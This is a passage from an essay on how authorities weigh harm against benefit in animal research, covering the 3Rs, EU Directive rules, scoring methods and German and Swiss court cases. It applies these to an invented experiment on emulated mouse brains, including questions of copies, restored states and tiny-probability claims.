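A reviewer can check the calculation in a minute, but the result depends heavily on d, which the applicant chooses. If the applicant assumes 20 seconds and the drug achieves only 10, the laboratory will shock 32 mice with less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. The smallest study is therefore not always best, and Article 4 of the Directive requires reduction only as far as the project's objectives allow. Many authorities have lacked the information to judge sample sizes. Only 8 per cent of the Swiss applications that Vogt and colleagues examined described such a calculation.

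Some ways of using fewer animals also limit what a study can show. Researchers often use only males to keep their data simple. According to Muscat's report of a talk by Natasha Karp of AstraZeneca, more than 72 per cent of pain studies used only males. Such a study may use fewer mice but miss how the treatment works in females.

Reduction also applies project by project. An authority can make sure that each of a thousand projects uses as few mice as possible, but Article 4 does not limit the number of projects.

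### When sparing one animal burdens another

Reduction can conflict with refinement. If a laboratory uses the same 20 dogs for two studies, it spares 20 others, but each dog it uses goes through both studies. The Directive generally allows reuse only if the earlier procedures turned out mild or moderate, the animal has fully recovered, and the next procedure is not severe. The reuse must also follow veterinary advice that takes the animal's lifetime experience into account. In exceptional circumstances an authority can allow reuse after a severe procedure, but not if the animal has been through severe procedures more than once.

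People who want to minimise total suffering will often favour reusing an animal, because a new one would also have to endure transport and confinement, but others care most about the animal that suffers most and will prefer to spread the burden. The rules on reuse are a compromise that lets laboratories use fewer animals but limits what each may go through. Under these rules, an animal's past suffering still counts after it has recovered, which matters for emulations that researchers can restore to perfect health at will.

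### Making procedures gentler

For refinement, applicants describe the anaesthetic, the pain relief, the housing and the point at which they will step in. Vets and animal carers can often suggest improvements that researchers have missed. Laboratories commonly give rodents drugs through a tube passed down the throat, but Emma Robinson of the University of Bristol told the RSPCA forum that the animals will willingly take many substances in condensed milk or flavoured milkshake if staff accustom them to the treat at least a week beforehand. Another speaker reported that a picture of gravel under the tank improved the survival of zebrafish larvae and reduced their anxiety. Muscat also records Robinson's argument that such changes improve the data, because chronic stress distorts metabolism, immune function and responses to pain.

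Refinement can reduce harm much less when the harm is what the researchers are studying. Article 14 of the Directive normally requires anaesthesia, but the authority must consider whether it would defeat the purpose of the procedure. An anaesthetised mouse can't learn to fear a tone in the ordinary way. The laboratory could use a weaker shock, fewer trials and better cages, but it could not remove the fear and still test a drug against it.

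The same article forbids giving an animal a drug that stops it from showing pain unless it also has adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. A paralysed mouse looks calm even when it is in pain, so scoring its pain by its movements would make it seem that the procedure had been successfully refined.

### Experiments that pass and should not go ahead

The 3Rs may not settle the debate over animal use. *The 3Rs Principle* (Olsson, Franco and colleagues, 2012) argues that, partly because the principles contain many ambiguities, laboratories are unlikely ever to apply them fully, and the public is unlikely to accept whatever animal use would remain if they did.

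The 3Rs also take the aim of an experiment as given. The study that shocks mice for weeks to compare two receptors could pass all three checks, although nobody can think of a use for the answer. When an experiment needs its subjects to suffer, the question of whether to proceed is most pressing, but the 3Rs are least effective because there is little room for refinement.

This is a good reason not to treat the 3Rs as the whole of ethical review, but it doesn't justify dropping them, since people who disagree about how much a mouse matters can agree that nobody should hurt one needlessly. The limits of the 3Rs matter more under the American Animal Welfare Act regulations, which do not require a harm-benefit analysis.

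### Whether an emulated mouse replaces a mouse

Sandberg has described an emulation as the logical end point of replacing animal experiments with computer models. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of one of his talks, calls an emulation "the ideal lab animal" but suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its copy. Bostrom's *The Interests of Digital Minds* (2018) proposes that something like the 3Rs should guide research on some digital creatures, but adds that rules suited to animals may not suit digital minds.

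In io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg observes that researchers can't test on simulated animals until they have accurate simulations, and that building them will probably take tests on living animals. A laboratory that claims to spare mice by using an emulation should therefore subtract the mice needed to build and validate it.

If the copies can suffer, the laboratory has also moved some of the harm from live mice to the copies, and it may have increased the total. A comparable study with live mice might use 40 animals, while the invented experiment uses 10,000 copies because they are cheap. The laboratory would still report a complete replacement on a form that counts only live animals.

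Replacing the subject as well as the animal would require a system with less capacity to suffer. The laboratory could follow the example of Article 13 of the Directive, which favours procedures that use animals with the lowest capacity for pain and distress, provided that the procedures are likely to give satisfactory results. It could first test its edits on an emulated fragment of the brain, such as the circuits of the amygdala fed with recorded signals, and discard every edit that fails to weaken the circuits' response to the tone. Or it could use a coarser model of the whole brain that reproduces average activity but not individual neurons. It would then test only the most promising edits in a complete emulation.

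A fragment or a crude model might still feel something, so neither is certain to be harmless. Testing on either could also lead the laboratory to reject an edit that would have worked in a whole brain. The laboratory can measure that error by testing a few rejected edits in the full emulation, but it has no way to measure how much 5,000 frightened copies suffered.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) give a reason to hold experiments on emulated minds to a higher standard than animal experiments. They accept that limited harm to digital beings might be justified where people could permissibly treat humans or animals in a similar way, but they think the exceptions may be narrower for digital minds because it may be more feasible to design ones that achieve important goals without suffering. Breeders cannot supply a mouse that feels no pain but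 is otherwise normal, though a programmer might come close to making one. Laboratories should therefore have to show why their research question needs a complete mouse that suffers.

### Reduction when copies are nearly free

The cost of breeding and housing live mice somewhat limits how many are used, even if reviewers are lax. Copies of an emulated mind cost little more than the computing, so an authority would have to set the limit.

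The first step could be to forbid exact repeats, since a second identical run can reveal a hardware fault but adds no information about fear. If the 5,000 unaltered copies in the hypothetical experiment are exact duplicates, the laboratory needs to run only one and can reuse its recording for every comparison.

Varied runs add information, but each one adds less than the last. If freezing times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, 100 runs would give the average to within about 4 seconds, and 10,000 runs to within about 0.4. A decision about treatment is unlikely to depend on that difference.

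Emulation also allows a better comparison than any live experiment. The laboratory can give an edited copy and an unaltered one the same input and random numbers, so that at first only the edit makes them differ. Small differences in brain activity can grow, so the match won't last, and the laboratory will need several pairs to separate a steady effect from chance. It should still need fewer copies than with unmatched groups. It could also test the edit in stages instead of running thousands of versions at the same time. A first round of 50 widely spaced versions would show which strengths and locations are worth exploring, and the laboratory would not have to run most of the versions that would fail.

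The total should also include emulations that researchers discard while building a good one. Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the ethical concerns the field will face. If a laboratory builds 300 faulty mouse emulations before it gets one right and reports only the experiment on the last, it leaves out the subjects most likely to have been in a bad state.

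Researchers disagree about whether an exact repeat also doubles the suffering. *Replication Ethics* (2017) treats the ethical weight of several copies as an open question even if emulations are conscious. In a paper on duplicated brains, Bostrom considers someone about to copy a brain in severe pain. If identical brains share a single experience, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason to object to making it. He finds this implausible, because torturing a person would not become less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, such copies probably exist, and the shared-experience view would then imply that nobody can ever cause any pain. He concludes that two identical brains have two experiences. Bostrom and Shulman likewise hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one.

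Bostrom's argument is persuasive, but an authority doesn't need to accept it to apply reduction. If researchers would learn nothing from an exact repeat of an experiment, the repeat has no benefit to weigh against even a small chance of harm.

Bostrom imagines splitting a computer lengthwise until it becomes two. He counts one stream of experience while the halves are linked at every component, so that neither can compute independently, and two once they are insulated from each other. On this view, a laboratory that runs every emulated mouse on two independent servers, in case one fails, has twice as many subjects as its protocol states. Saving the emulation's state every few seconds would give much the same protection with one run.

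### Virtual painkillers and early stopping

Sandberg's best-known proposal is virtual pain relief. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he suggests it could work far better than real painkillers, because researchers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. A real drug wears off, affects other organs and may change the result. Removing one pathway from a model could avoid much of this, if researchers know which one to remove.

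That condition is hard to meet. If researchers cut the connections that carry fear to an emulated mouse's muscles, the mouse stops freezing but may be as frightened as before. It would then be the digital equivalent of the paralysed animal that Article 14 is meant to protect. An authority should ask for evidence that the change acts on the processing of pain or fear, not only on its expression. The experiment should still be reviewed even if the pain relief works, because the Directive covers an animal even when an anaesthetic has removed its pain.

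As Ars Technica points out, the proposal also assumes that pain is the only source of suffering. But in the talk that io9 reports, Sandberg also calls for a high quality of life for virtual subjects, which might require richer surroundings if the simulated world is too dull. For a mouse, that could mean nesting material, places to hide and other mice. Adding other mice would increase the number of subjects, unless simple programs could imitate them convincingly.

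In the invented experiment, virtual painkillers could dull the shocks but would interfere with the learning that depends on them. The laboratory could reduce the harm more by teaching one copy to fear the tone, saving its state, and starting every other copy from there, with the edits applied afterwards. One mouse would then receive the shocks instead of 10,000. This would also match the medical aim better, because people with post-traumatic stress disorder seek treatment after the trauma. Each copy would still remember the shocks and be afraid when it heard the tone.

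The laboratory could shorten that fear by stopping each test as soon as it had recorded the result. If the laboratory needs only the first 30 seconds of freezing, it has no reason to leave the tone on for five minutes, and software can pause the run as soon as those 30 seconds end. The software could also stop any copy whose fear failed to subside. The laboratory could base this cutoff on signs that vets have linked to severe distress in living mice, with a wide margin for error.

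Researchers could end such a run by storing the emulation instead of deleting it. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers may have a duty to care for brain-damaged human emulations, and that it is uncertain whether they could store them while working on a better version. For a mouse left permanently afraid, storage seems easier to defend than continuing the run, because it stops the fear at once and might allow repair later.

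### Whether restoring a saved state undoes the harm

A laboratory that restores an emulated mouse to the state saved before a shock might claim that it has undone the harm.

Restoring the mouse prevents later harm by removing the learned fear, the dread of the next trial and any damage to the model. But if the copy could feel, the shock still hurt when it happened. A drug that made surgical patients forget the operation without dulling the pain would not be an acceptable anaesthetic. Bostrom and Shulman hold that repetition increases the amount of experience, so a mouse restored and shocked 100 times has 100 painful experiences, even though it remembers none of them.

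The European rules on reuse support the same conclusion, but less clearly. A restored copy would always meet the requirement of full recovery, but the rules also limit the severity of earlier procedures, which suggests that earlier harm still matters after recovery. The laboratory could reply that this limit exists because animals, unlike restored copies, carry hidden effects from one procedure to the next. An authority could reasonably accept that reply when assessing cumulative distress and still count each shock.

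Restoration also makes the number of subjects easy to manipulate. Running one saved mouse 10,000 times in succession involves the same computations as running 10,000 copies side by side, but a laboratory could call the first design an experiment on a single subject and claim to have reduced the number of subjects from 10,000 to one. Authorities should therefore count runs and their length, as in the subject-hours calculation, rather than the number of mice the laboratory reports.

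Death is different, because restoring the emulation may undo part of the harm. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly ends experience and identity. An emulation destroyed and restored from a backup loses only the memories formed since the backup, which he calls a partial death. This seems minor for an emulated mouse that loses two days in a cage, but it would be more serious for an emulated human who had spent those days falling in love or changing their mind about the experiment. BioEdge also questions whether repeatedly deleting copies respects the software's dignity.

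A human emulation could also volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if the laboratory agreed to delete the copy that suffers and start a backup afterwards. Sandberg leaves open whether this would be moral. Current rules on self-experimentation would forbid it, though he notes that views about acceptable suffering have changed before. The backup would not remember the pain, but that doesn't help the copy that suffers. That copy should at least be able to stop the experiment, whatever it agreed to beforehand. Even with that right, its consent may not be enough to justify the experiment. Bostrom and Shulman think people should avoid making minds that will probably suffer, even ones that would be glad to exist, because their makers could have designed them to consent.

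## How harm is weighed against benefit

Once the 3Rs check has removed avoidable harm, the authority must decide whether the benefit justifies the remaining harm. The Directive requires this decision but sets out no procedure for making it. Hajosi and Grimm found that only six of 30 European countries have published guidance.

Existing methods for weighing harm against benefit use either discussion or scoring. In a discussion, committee members exchange reasons without fixed criteria and usually vote. A scoring method defines measurable criteria for harm and benefit, gives each a weight, and compares the results by a fixed procedure. Committees can adapt a discussion to an unusual project, but they may treat similar projects differently. Scoring is more consistent, but reviewers seldom use it because they find it too technical and too rigid for new kinds of research.

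### Bateson's cube

The British zoologist Patrick Bateson published the best-known method in *New Scientist* in 1986. A committee rates a project from low to high on the animals' suffering, the quality of the research and the certainty of medical benefit. These three scales form the edges of a cube, and the ratings fix a point inside it. The cube is solid around the corner where suffering is high, the research is poor and the benefit is doubtful. The committee should refuse any project whose point falls in the solid part and can approve the others.

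The shape of the solid part sets the rule, so the committee doesn't have to add or multiply anything. Excellent research that causes little suffering can pass with no foreseeable medical use, while research that causes great suffering needs both high quality and a nearly certain benefit. A committee could approve the live-mouse fear study if it used a few weak shocks and blinded scoring, even though the drug will probably fail. Hundreds of strong shocks would put the study in the solid part, given the same doubtful benefit. The committee still has to decide where the solid part begins, and a cautious one could make it fill most of the cube.

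Bateson's cube has no edge for the size of the benefit. The European Commission's guidance on project evaluation, which an expert group wrote in 2013, contains a modified version with edges for harm, benefit and likelihood of success. In this version, poor research counts against a project mainly by making success less likely. Jörgensen and colleagues would give quality a bigger role. They want committees to weigh harm against benefit only if they first find that a study's design is valid.

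### Scores

In 1992 David Porter proposed a points system in *Nature*. Reviewers rate eight features of an experiment, including its aim, its chance of success, the species, the pain and the number of animals, and add up the ratings. An experiment with a lower total is easier to justify.

When reviewers add ratings together, a good rating on one feature can make up for a bad one on another, so excellent housing could partly compensate for a study's having almost no chance of working. Multiplying the size of a benefit by the chance of achieving it avoids this problem, because a study with no chance of success then scores zero for benefit, however important its aim.

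Both kinds of score depend on numbers that somebody has to choose. Suppose a scheme gives mild, moderate and severe harm 1, 2 and 3 points, does the same for low, intermediate and high benefit, and approves any project whose benefit score at least equals its harm score. An experiment with severe harm and high benefit passes because both score 3. If the designers give severe harm 10 points instead, the same experiment fails.

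### Colours instead of numbers

In *Recommendations for Addressing Harm–Benefit Analysis and Implementation in Ethical Evaluation* (2016), Laber, Newcomer and colleagues tried to keep the structure of a scoring system without the arithmetic. They wrote for a joint working group of AALAS and FELASA, the American and European laboratory animal science organizations.

Reviewers fill in one table for harm and one for benefit. The harm table starts from the "five freedoms" of animal welfare: freedom from hunger and thirst, from discomfort, from pain and disease, from fear and distress, and freedom to behave normally. Reviewers then consider factors that can lessen or worsen the harm, such as the species, how long the procedure lasts, when the experimenters will stop it, the housing and the skill of the staff. They describe each factor briefly, note what mitigates or aggravates it, and give it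 a shade from white to crimson. Dogs housed together in pens with outdoor access might get white for housing, while an animal alone in a small metabolic cage would get crimson.

The benefit table includes the importance of the outcome, the likelihood of success, the quality of the design, how soon anyone could use the results, and how the researchers will publish them. Each gets a single shade. The committee then compares the two tables and decides, preferably by consensus, whether to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes.

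Laber and her colleagues left out numbers so that committees would not be tempted to let a calculation decide, although they allow plus signs instead of shades. They also avoided green because it might suggest that some animal experiments raise no ethical concern. For a quick first sorting, they recommend a two-by-two grid of low or high harm and low or high benefit. Committees will very likely reject experiments with high harm and low benefit, and those with low harm and high benefit cause little controversy, so committees can spend their time on the other two combinations.

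The tables make it harder to overlook something, but they don't determine the decision. Laber and colleagues accept that the factors carry different weights and that a single factor could decide the outcome. Two committees could therefore colour every box the same way and still disagree about the project. FELASA now labels the recommendations as outdated on its page *Harm-benefit analysis of animal studies*.

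### The British inspectors

*The Harm–Benefit Analysis Process* (Animals in Science Regulation Unit, 2015) describes how Britain's Home Office reviewed proposed animal experiments as of December 2015. The Home Office relied on trained inspectors, all of them vets or doctors. An applicant could show an inspector an early idea or a draft. The research establishment's own review body then considered the project before the inspector assessed the formal application, sometimes with advice from colleagues, outside experts or a national committee. The inspector recommended granting or refusing a licence, and officials decided on behalf of the minister.

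The inspector began with the severity class of each protocol (the set of procedures an animal would undergo). Because the class reflects only the worst case, the inspector also considered how many animals would reach each level of severity and for how long, how the effects would accumulate over an animal's life, and the harms of laboratory life, such as confinement and handling.

To assess benefit, inspectors counted the specific results a project could deliver. "Cancer research" was too vague, but learning how a tumour develops its blood supply, to inform a drug that stops it growing, was specific enough. Inspectors could also count indirect benefits. The document gives the example of research on the venom of a lizard, the Gila monster, that led to a treatment for type 2 diabetes. Inspectors judged how likely a project was to succeed from factors such as the animal model, the plan of work,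 the funding and the applicant's record.

The inspector then gave the harms and the benefits an overall weight in words and decided whether the benefits justified the harms. The unit describes this as a "value-laden judgement" and gives no numerical threshold. Its example of an important and likely benefit is work on a fatal childhood disease by a world-leading expert with ten years' experience of the animal model. The disease is a good reason to think the benefit important, but the expert's standing is weaker evidence that she will succeed, given that Vogt and her colleagues found fewer measures against bias in papers from more prestigious journals.

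### Weighing harm against knowledge

The newest method, the "compound model" of Hajosi and Grimm, combines parts of existing guidance. The authority first rates the outcome (what people will know after the project) as low, intermediate or high, according to its relevance and the chance of achieving it. It then assigns the project to the severity class of its worst-affected animal. In an example with 325 rodents, the whole project is classed as severe because 50 animals have lethal tumours, although 150 of the others are expected to show no signs of illness.

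These two ratings place the project in one box of a grid with four severity classes and three levels of outcome. A green box means that the outcome outweighs or balances the harm, so the authority should approve the project. A red box means that the harm outweighs the outcome. The committee separately rates the practical benefit from negligible to substantial, but this rating and the number of animals can shift a project only within its box.

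They give the outcome this role because the harm is a direct means to it. Without the planned number of mice, the researchers would not find out whether the drug works. But hurting more mice would not make it more likely that someone later turns the knowledge into a medicine.

This explains why the harm is necessary but not why it is justified. Suppose two equally well-designed studies will show whether a drug works in mice, and both cause severe suffering. One drug is for a fatal disease in children and the other is for baldness. Both studies produce the same kind of knowledge with equal certainty, but most people would approve only the first because of what the knowledge is for. The compound model can distinguish between the studies if the committee rates the baldness result as less relevant, but then the committee is counting practical benefit as part of relevance.

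Their argument about numbers has a similar weakness. They hold that a project's number of animals is either correct or incorrect, because one fewer would spoil the result and one more would break the rule on reduction. But in the fear study, the correct number was 16 mice per group to detect one size of effect and 64 to detect an effect half as large. An authority can reasonably ask whether detecting the smaller effect justifies frightening 96 more mice across the two groups.

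Hajosi and Grimm also drop the Directive's phrase "taking into account ethical considerations" as a separate step. They argue that an authority must apply the law, so it can't refuse a project because one member rejects all use of animals, or ignore the harm because another thinks only beings who can make agreements have moral status. This is a good reason to exclude views that contradict the law, but the phrase could still have a use, because the law leaves many cases open and ethical reasons can help decide them. Hajosi and Grimm acknowledge that no one has yet tested the grid with working committees.

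### Whether harm and benefit need a common unit

Laber and colleagues concede that harm and benefit have no common "currency", and the Animals in Science Regulation Unit notes that neither has agreed units. Critics can argue that if nothing measures both a mouse's fear and the value of understanding a receptor, the claim that one outweighs the other has no clear meaning, and a committee that makes it may only be reporting its members' preferences.

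People often compare things that share no unit. A patient chooses between an operation that relieves more pain and one that preserves more movement. A judge decides how many months in prison a burglary deserves without a formula for converting crimes into months. We can criticise such decisions for ignoring a relevant fact or for treating similar cases differently, so they are more than preferences.

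A committee can work in the same way. Suppose it has approved a project that causes moderate suffering for a vaccine with a fair chance of success. If the next project causes less suffering for a more promising vaccine, the committee has to approve that too or name a relevant difference. It only needs to rank the harms against each other and the benefits against each other. Over time its decisions would form a body of precedents, as Hajosi and Grimm hope will happen if committees record their reasons.

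Structured judgement can do without a common unit for suffering and benefit in most cases. But when a project is both more harmful and more valuable than any the committee has seen, precedent doesn't settle whether to approve it. The committee then has to decide how much benefit would justify the added suffering, and its decision implies a rough rate of exchange between the two. Structured judgement still has an advantage over a score, because the committee has to defend that decision openly, whereas in a scoring system it can be hidden in the choice of points.

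### What Swedish committees had to weigh

All these methods depend on a committee knowing what the harm and the benefit are, but committees often did not know this for the 44 Swedish applications from 2020 that Jörgensen and colleagues examined. Almost a third of the applicants did not mention harm in the main part of the form. In the section for their own ethical weighing, only three described how bad the harm would be and how long it would last, and one of those said only that the trials were fairly short and the interventions limited.

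The summaries for non-specialists were no better. One stated that the animals would suffer no negative effects, although the form listed several invasive procedures and the committee had classed the project as severe. Only five applications gave clear criteria, for every procedure, for ending an animal's suffering early.

The committees approved all 44 projects, each for the maximum five years. They seldom asked how likely a project was to succeed, or challenged applicants who wrote as if success were certain. In a Swedish survey that Jörgensen and her colleagues cite, only 59 per cent of researchers later thought their research had achieved its goals.

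Because the study examined documents, it can't rule out that committee members weighed harm against benefit. They may have worked out the harm from the listed procedures or discussed it at a meeting without writing anything down. The full analysis of the decisions is to appear separately. Even so, a member who wanted to weigh the two would usually have had to guess how likely the benefit was, and often how great the harm would be.

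### Refusals that turned on the weighing

The number of refusals is a poor guide to how often weighing harm against benefit matters. According to the Animals in Science Regulation Unit, British inspectors seldom rejected a formal application, because applicants had usually revised or withdrawn unsuitable projects earlier. But a few disputes in Switzerland and Germany have reached the courts, where judges had to say what a proper weighing involves.

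In October 2009 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ended a dispute over macaque research in Zurich that had stopped Kevan Martin's work. The canton's veterinary office had approved two projects on the monkeys' brains, but its advisory commission on animal experiments had successfully appealed against the approvals. The court let the refusals stand. It ranked freedom of research and animal protection equally, so the authority had to weigh them against each other in each case. The court found that the burden on the monkeys was considerable and that any practical benefit was uncertain and remote. It also gave weight to monkeys' closeness to humans. It did not rule out all basic research on primates.

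The courts in Bremen reached the opposite result in a similar dispute. In Andreas Kreiter's experiments, macaques sit in a chair with their heads fixed and solve visual tasks for something to drink, while electrodes record from their brains. Surgeons first attach a holder to each monkey's skull and make openings for the electrodes. The authority licensed this work from 1998 and first refused it in 2008, according to Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2026), a decision of the city's administrative court. Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2010) overturned that refusal and ordered a new decision. On appeal, a higher court found in December 2012 that the experiments complied with the animal welfare act, and the Federal Administrative Court rejected a further challenge in January 2014, according to DRZE's *Basic research on primates in Bremen*.

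The authority refused again in November 2023, judging the harm to be severe or very severe and the likely gain in knowledge low. In April 2024 the administrative court let most of the work continue for the time being. The authority had argued that even basic research needs a probable clinical use in the near future. According to taz's *Bremer Affenversuche dürfen weitergehen*, the court replied that the benefit of basic research may remain more or less abstract, and that opinion polls can't decide the balance between animal protection and freedom of research.

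The court also found the authority's evidence inadequate. One of the authority's experts on the monkeys' suffering held a senior post in an association that wants to abolish all animal experiments, which gave the judges reason to fear bias. Another, the state's animal welfare commissioner, had not shown that her method met scientific standards. The authority had not commissioned an expert report on the importance of the research.

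It then obtained several more reports, including one on the importance of the research and one on the remains of five monkeys that had died. It concluded that the harm was severe and the importance low or at most medium. On 2 March 2026 the court decided that these reports still did not provide enough facts to assess either the harm or the importance. According to Verwaltungsgericht Bremen's *Erneuter Eilantrag auf Fortführung von Tierversuchen an der Universität Bremen* (2026), the court's press release, the judges instead compared the consequences of stopping the work with those of letting it continue until the main case was decided. They found that stopping would irreversibly damage the research, and on the available evidence they could not rate the monkeys' burden as more than moderate. Kreiter could therefore continue with his 16 macaques and train ten new ones, but he could not operate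 on the new ones.

A monkey's suffering in the meantime is irreversible too. The court took this suffering into account, but at the lower grade, because the evidence for the higher grade had failed. Uncertainty about the harm therefore favoured the researcher. If judges reasoned the same way about an emulated mouse, whose suffering would be far harder to prove, a laboratory could probably continue its experiments as long as the experts disagreed.

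After at least eight court cases, Kreiter's laboratory will close because of a staffing decision rather than a court ruling. *Ende der ungeliebten Affenforschung*, in taz, says Bremen's science senator has reported that primate research will stop when Kreiter's professorship or the project's permit ends. Kreiter retires in spring 2030. The university calls this an ordinary change of research focus.

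A German case from August 2026 shows how much can depend on the severity class. Researchers in Bonn wanted to sew pairs of mice together so that their blood would mix, as part of work on a malaria vaccine. The authority approved the experiment and then withdrew its approval. A court in Cologne upheld the withdrawal (Deutschlandfunk Nova, *Gericht bestätigt Verbot von Tierversuchen*). The university can still appeal. *Mäuse aneinandernähen*, a press release from a group that campaigns against animal experiments, reposted by Mittelstand Cafe, gives more of the reasoning. The mice would have stayed joined for eight weeks. The court considered this at least severe, whereas the applicant had called it moderate and had not submitted enough evidence to justify severe harm. The approval had also bypassed the advisory commission. According to the same release, researchers in Hannover had to stop similar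 experiments in 2006, and the state authority said it had ranked animal welfare above the gain in knowledge.

### The emulated mice in a cube and in a score

Suppose an authority applied Bateson's cube to the invented experiment as the laboratory first submitted it. The suffering is severe because the experiment leaves copies with lasting fear. The quality of the research is middling, since the software prevents some bias but all the copies come from one mouse and nobody has tested such an edit in a living one. The likelihood of benefit is low because a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder is a remote prospect. The experiment falls in the solid part of the cube, so the authority refuses it.

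The ratings also show what the laboratory could change. Stopping those copies early would probably reduce the suffering to moderate. Checking a few edits in living mice and copying several animals would raise the quality of the research. The revised experiment might pass even though its medical benefit remained doubtful.

A multiplying score needs figures. One simple version is

score = (size of benefit × chance of achieving it) ÷ (number of subjects × hours of distress for each)

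If 9,900 copies are afraid for half an hour each and 100 remain afraid for two full days, the harm is 9,750 subject-hours of fear. The record of animal research suggests roughly one approved therapy for every 300 studies. If half of the findings from an emulation hold in living mice, the rate falls to one in 600. Suppose a successful treatment would free 60,000 people from the disorder. The expected benefit is then 100 cured patients, or one for about every 98 subject-hours of fear.

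Many people would accept four days of a mouse's fear to cure one person, so they would approve the experiment that Bateson's cube excludes. Unlike the cube, the score takes into account how many people a treatment can help and the number of copies. But its result depends on the guess of 60,000 patients, and it gives the laboratory less reason to improve its design, because the experiment already passes.

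### Adding a one-in-a-million chance

The laboratory's backers now add their one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion lives, which counts as 8,000 lives in the score. Dividing 9,750 subject-hours by 8,000 gives about 73 minutes for each life, so a reviewer who relies on the score can refuse only by judging that much of a mouse's fear to be worse than a person's death.

Hardly anyone believes that. Suppose a reviewer who cares deeply about mice sets the limit at 1,000 hours of fear for each life saved. The laboratory could still run more than eight million copies, or it could keep to 10,000 and admit that the true chance was only one in 800 million. Even if all five probabilities behind the backers' estimate were three times too high, the experiment would pass easily. And since any laboratory that edits emulated brains could make the same claim, almost any experiment in the field would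 pass under this score. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth handing over a wallet.

The cube gives the experiment's backers much less support. A one-in-a-million chance is close to the bottom of any scale of certainty, so adding it doesn't change the experiment's position in the cube. In the modified cube, the benefit rises to the top of its scale, but because that scale is capped, saving eight billion people counts for little more than curing a common fatal disease. A committee can still refuse a severe experiment because its success is too unlikely.

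The score rightly takes the size of the benefit into account. It makes sense to spend money on tracking asteroids, although a large impact in any given year is extremely improbable. Suppose a severe experiment on 20 monkeys had a well-supported 2 per cent chance of producing a vaccine against a virus that would otherwise kill 50 million people. The experiment would save a million lives in expectation, so it would be a serious mistake to refuse it because 2 per cent is "low", as a strict application of Bateson's cube would.

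The score doesn't depend on how the probability was estimated. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, but the backers multiplied five guesses. The score also leaves out the chance that learning to edit fear makes an AI catastrophe more likely. Nobody knows whether that chance is larger or smaller than the one the backers estimated, and if both are one in a million, the expected saving of 8,000 lives falls to zero.

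The figure of "8,000 lives" also hides that the experiment will almost certainly save nobody. It has a tiny chance of saving everyone, whereas a vaccine that lowered everyone's risk of death by one in a million would almost certainly save about 8,000 people. Someone who cares only about expected numbers will treat the two alike, and that is a respectable position. But the same reasoning would let the backers seek a high rating for certainty on the cube by describing their benefit as a *certain* one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction. A committee should answer that the cube's certainty scale concerns whether anyone will actually benefit.

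The other methods fall between these two. Under the colour tables, the committee would give the claim a strong shade for importance and a weak one for likelihood, and would have to decide which mattered more. The British process required direct benefits to be realistic, achievable and measurable within a defined time, so the claim could count at most as an indirect benefit, and the inspector would ask for evidence. The claim would have the least influence under the compound model. What the experiment can teach about fear in one emulated mouse is perhaps of intermediate value. If the box for intermediate value and severe harm is red, no claim about the future of humanity, however well supported, can turn it green.

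An authority could avoid both mistakes by checking the evidence for the claimed probability of success before it considers the size of the benefit. If independent experts can defend that probability, at least roughly, and explain why it is larger than the chance of making matters worse, the authority should take the size of the benefit into account, even when success is unlikely. The backers' claim would currently fail this test.

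An authority can also check whether such claims are consistent with one another. Suppose the political body that judges the field decides that emulation research as a whole has a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping AI under control. A thousand experiments that each claimed a one-in-a-million chance would together account for that entire chance. An authority that reviewed each application separately would not notice when later claims exceeded the total.

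## Limits that benefit may not outweigh, and the emergency exceptions

A reviewer who multiplies a tiny chance of benefit by eight billion lives can justify almost any experiment. European law guards against this by banning animal experiments that cause the worst suffering or use great apes, however valuable the results might be. But a government can lift either ban in exceptional cases. Research on humans has a stricter limit, because a benefit to other people can't replace the subject's consent.

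### The ceiling on suffering

Recital 23 of the EU Directive gives an ethical reason for an upper limit on what animals endure in experiments. Article 15(2) sets that limit by forbidding procedures that involve severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to be long-lasting and cannot be eased.

Most severe experiments remain legal, because the ban applies only when all these conditions hold. For example, an experiment that causes severe pain for an hour is allowed if it passes the harm-benefit analysis.

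The ban also doesn't cover long-lasting moderate distress. Annex VIII puts such distress in the severe class, but Article 15(2) applies only if the distress is itself severe. A laboratory could therefore get permission to keep a mouse moderately anxious for a month, but not severely anxious. The article doesn't specify how long counts as long-lasting, so the authority has to decide.

Laboratories can usually stay below the ceiling by killing the animal as soon as its suffering becomes severe, so that the suffering does not last. The ceiling mainly affects experiments in which an animal must be kept alive while suffering severely, such as those that follow an untreatable disease to its end.

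The same ceiling would rarely stop an experiment on emulations, because software can be paused at any moment. The laboratory with 10,000 emulated mice could comply by promising to stop every copy whose fear became severe and did not subside. It would break the rule only if it kept such copies running for simulated months to see whether the fear faded. Like the severity grade, the ceiling applies to each animal separately, so a laboratory could put a billion emulated mice through an hour of severe fear without exceeding it. A legislator who wanted to prevent that would need a second ceiling, on the total subject-hours of distress in a project.

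### Monkeys and great apes

The Directive restricts the purposes of experiments on primates. Under Article 8, laboratories may use monkeys for basic research, for preserving a species, or for work on life-threatening or debilitating conditions in humans, but they must show that no other species would do. The article defines "debilitating" broadly, as a reduction in a person's normal physical or psychological ability to function, so post-traumatic stress disorder would qualify. Laboratories may not use the most strictly protected endangered primates for basic research. Article 8 also bans experiments on great apes, such as chimpanzees and gorillas, unless a state uses the safeguard clause.

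Recital 17 justifies the restrictions by citing primates' genetic closeness to humans, the difficulty of meeting their social needs in a laboratory, and public concern. Only the second reason is directly about welfare. Someone who thinks only suffering matters could object that a shock may hurt a rat as much as a monkey. The recital's reasons would give an emulated human stronger protection than any ape, because the emulation would be closer to us than a chimpanzee is, and a laboratory could hardly meet its social needs with a virtual room.

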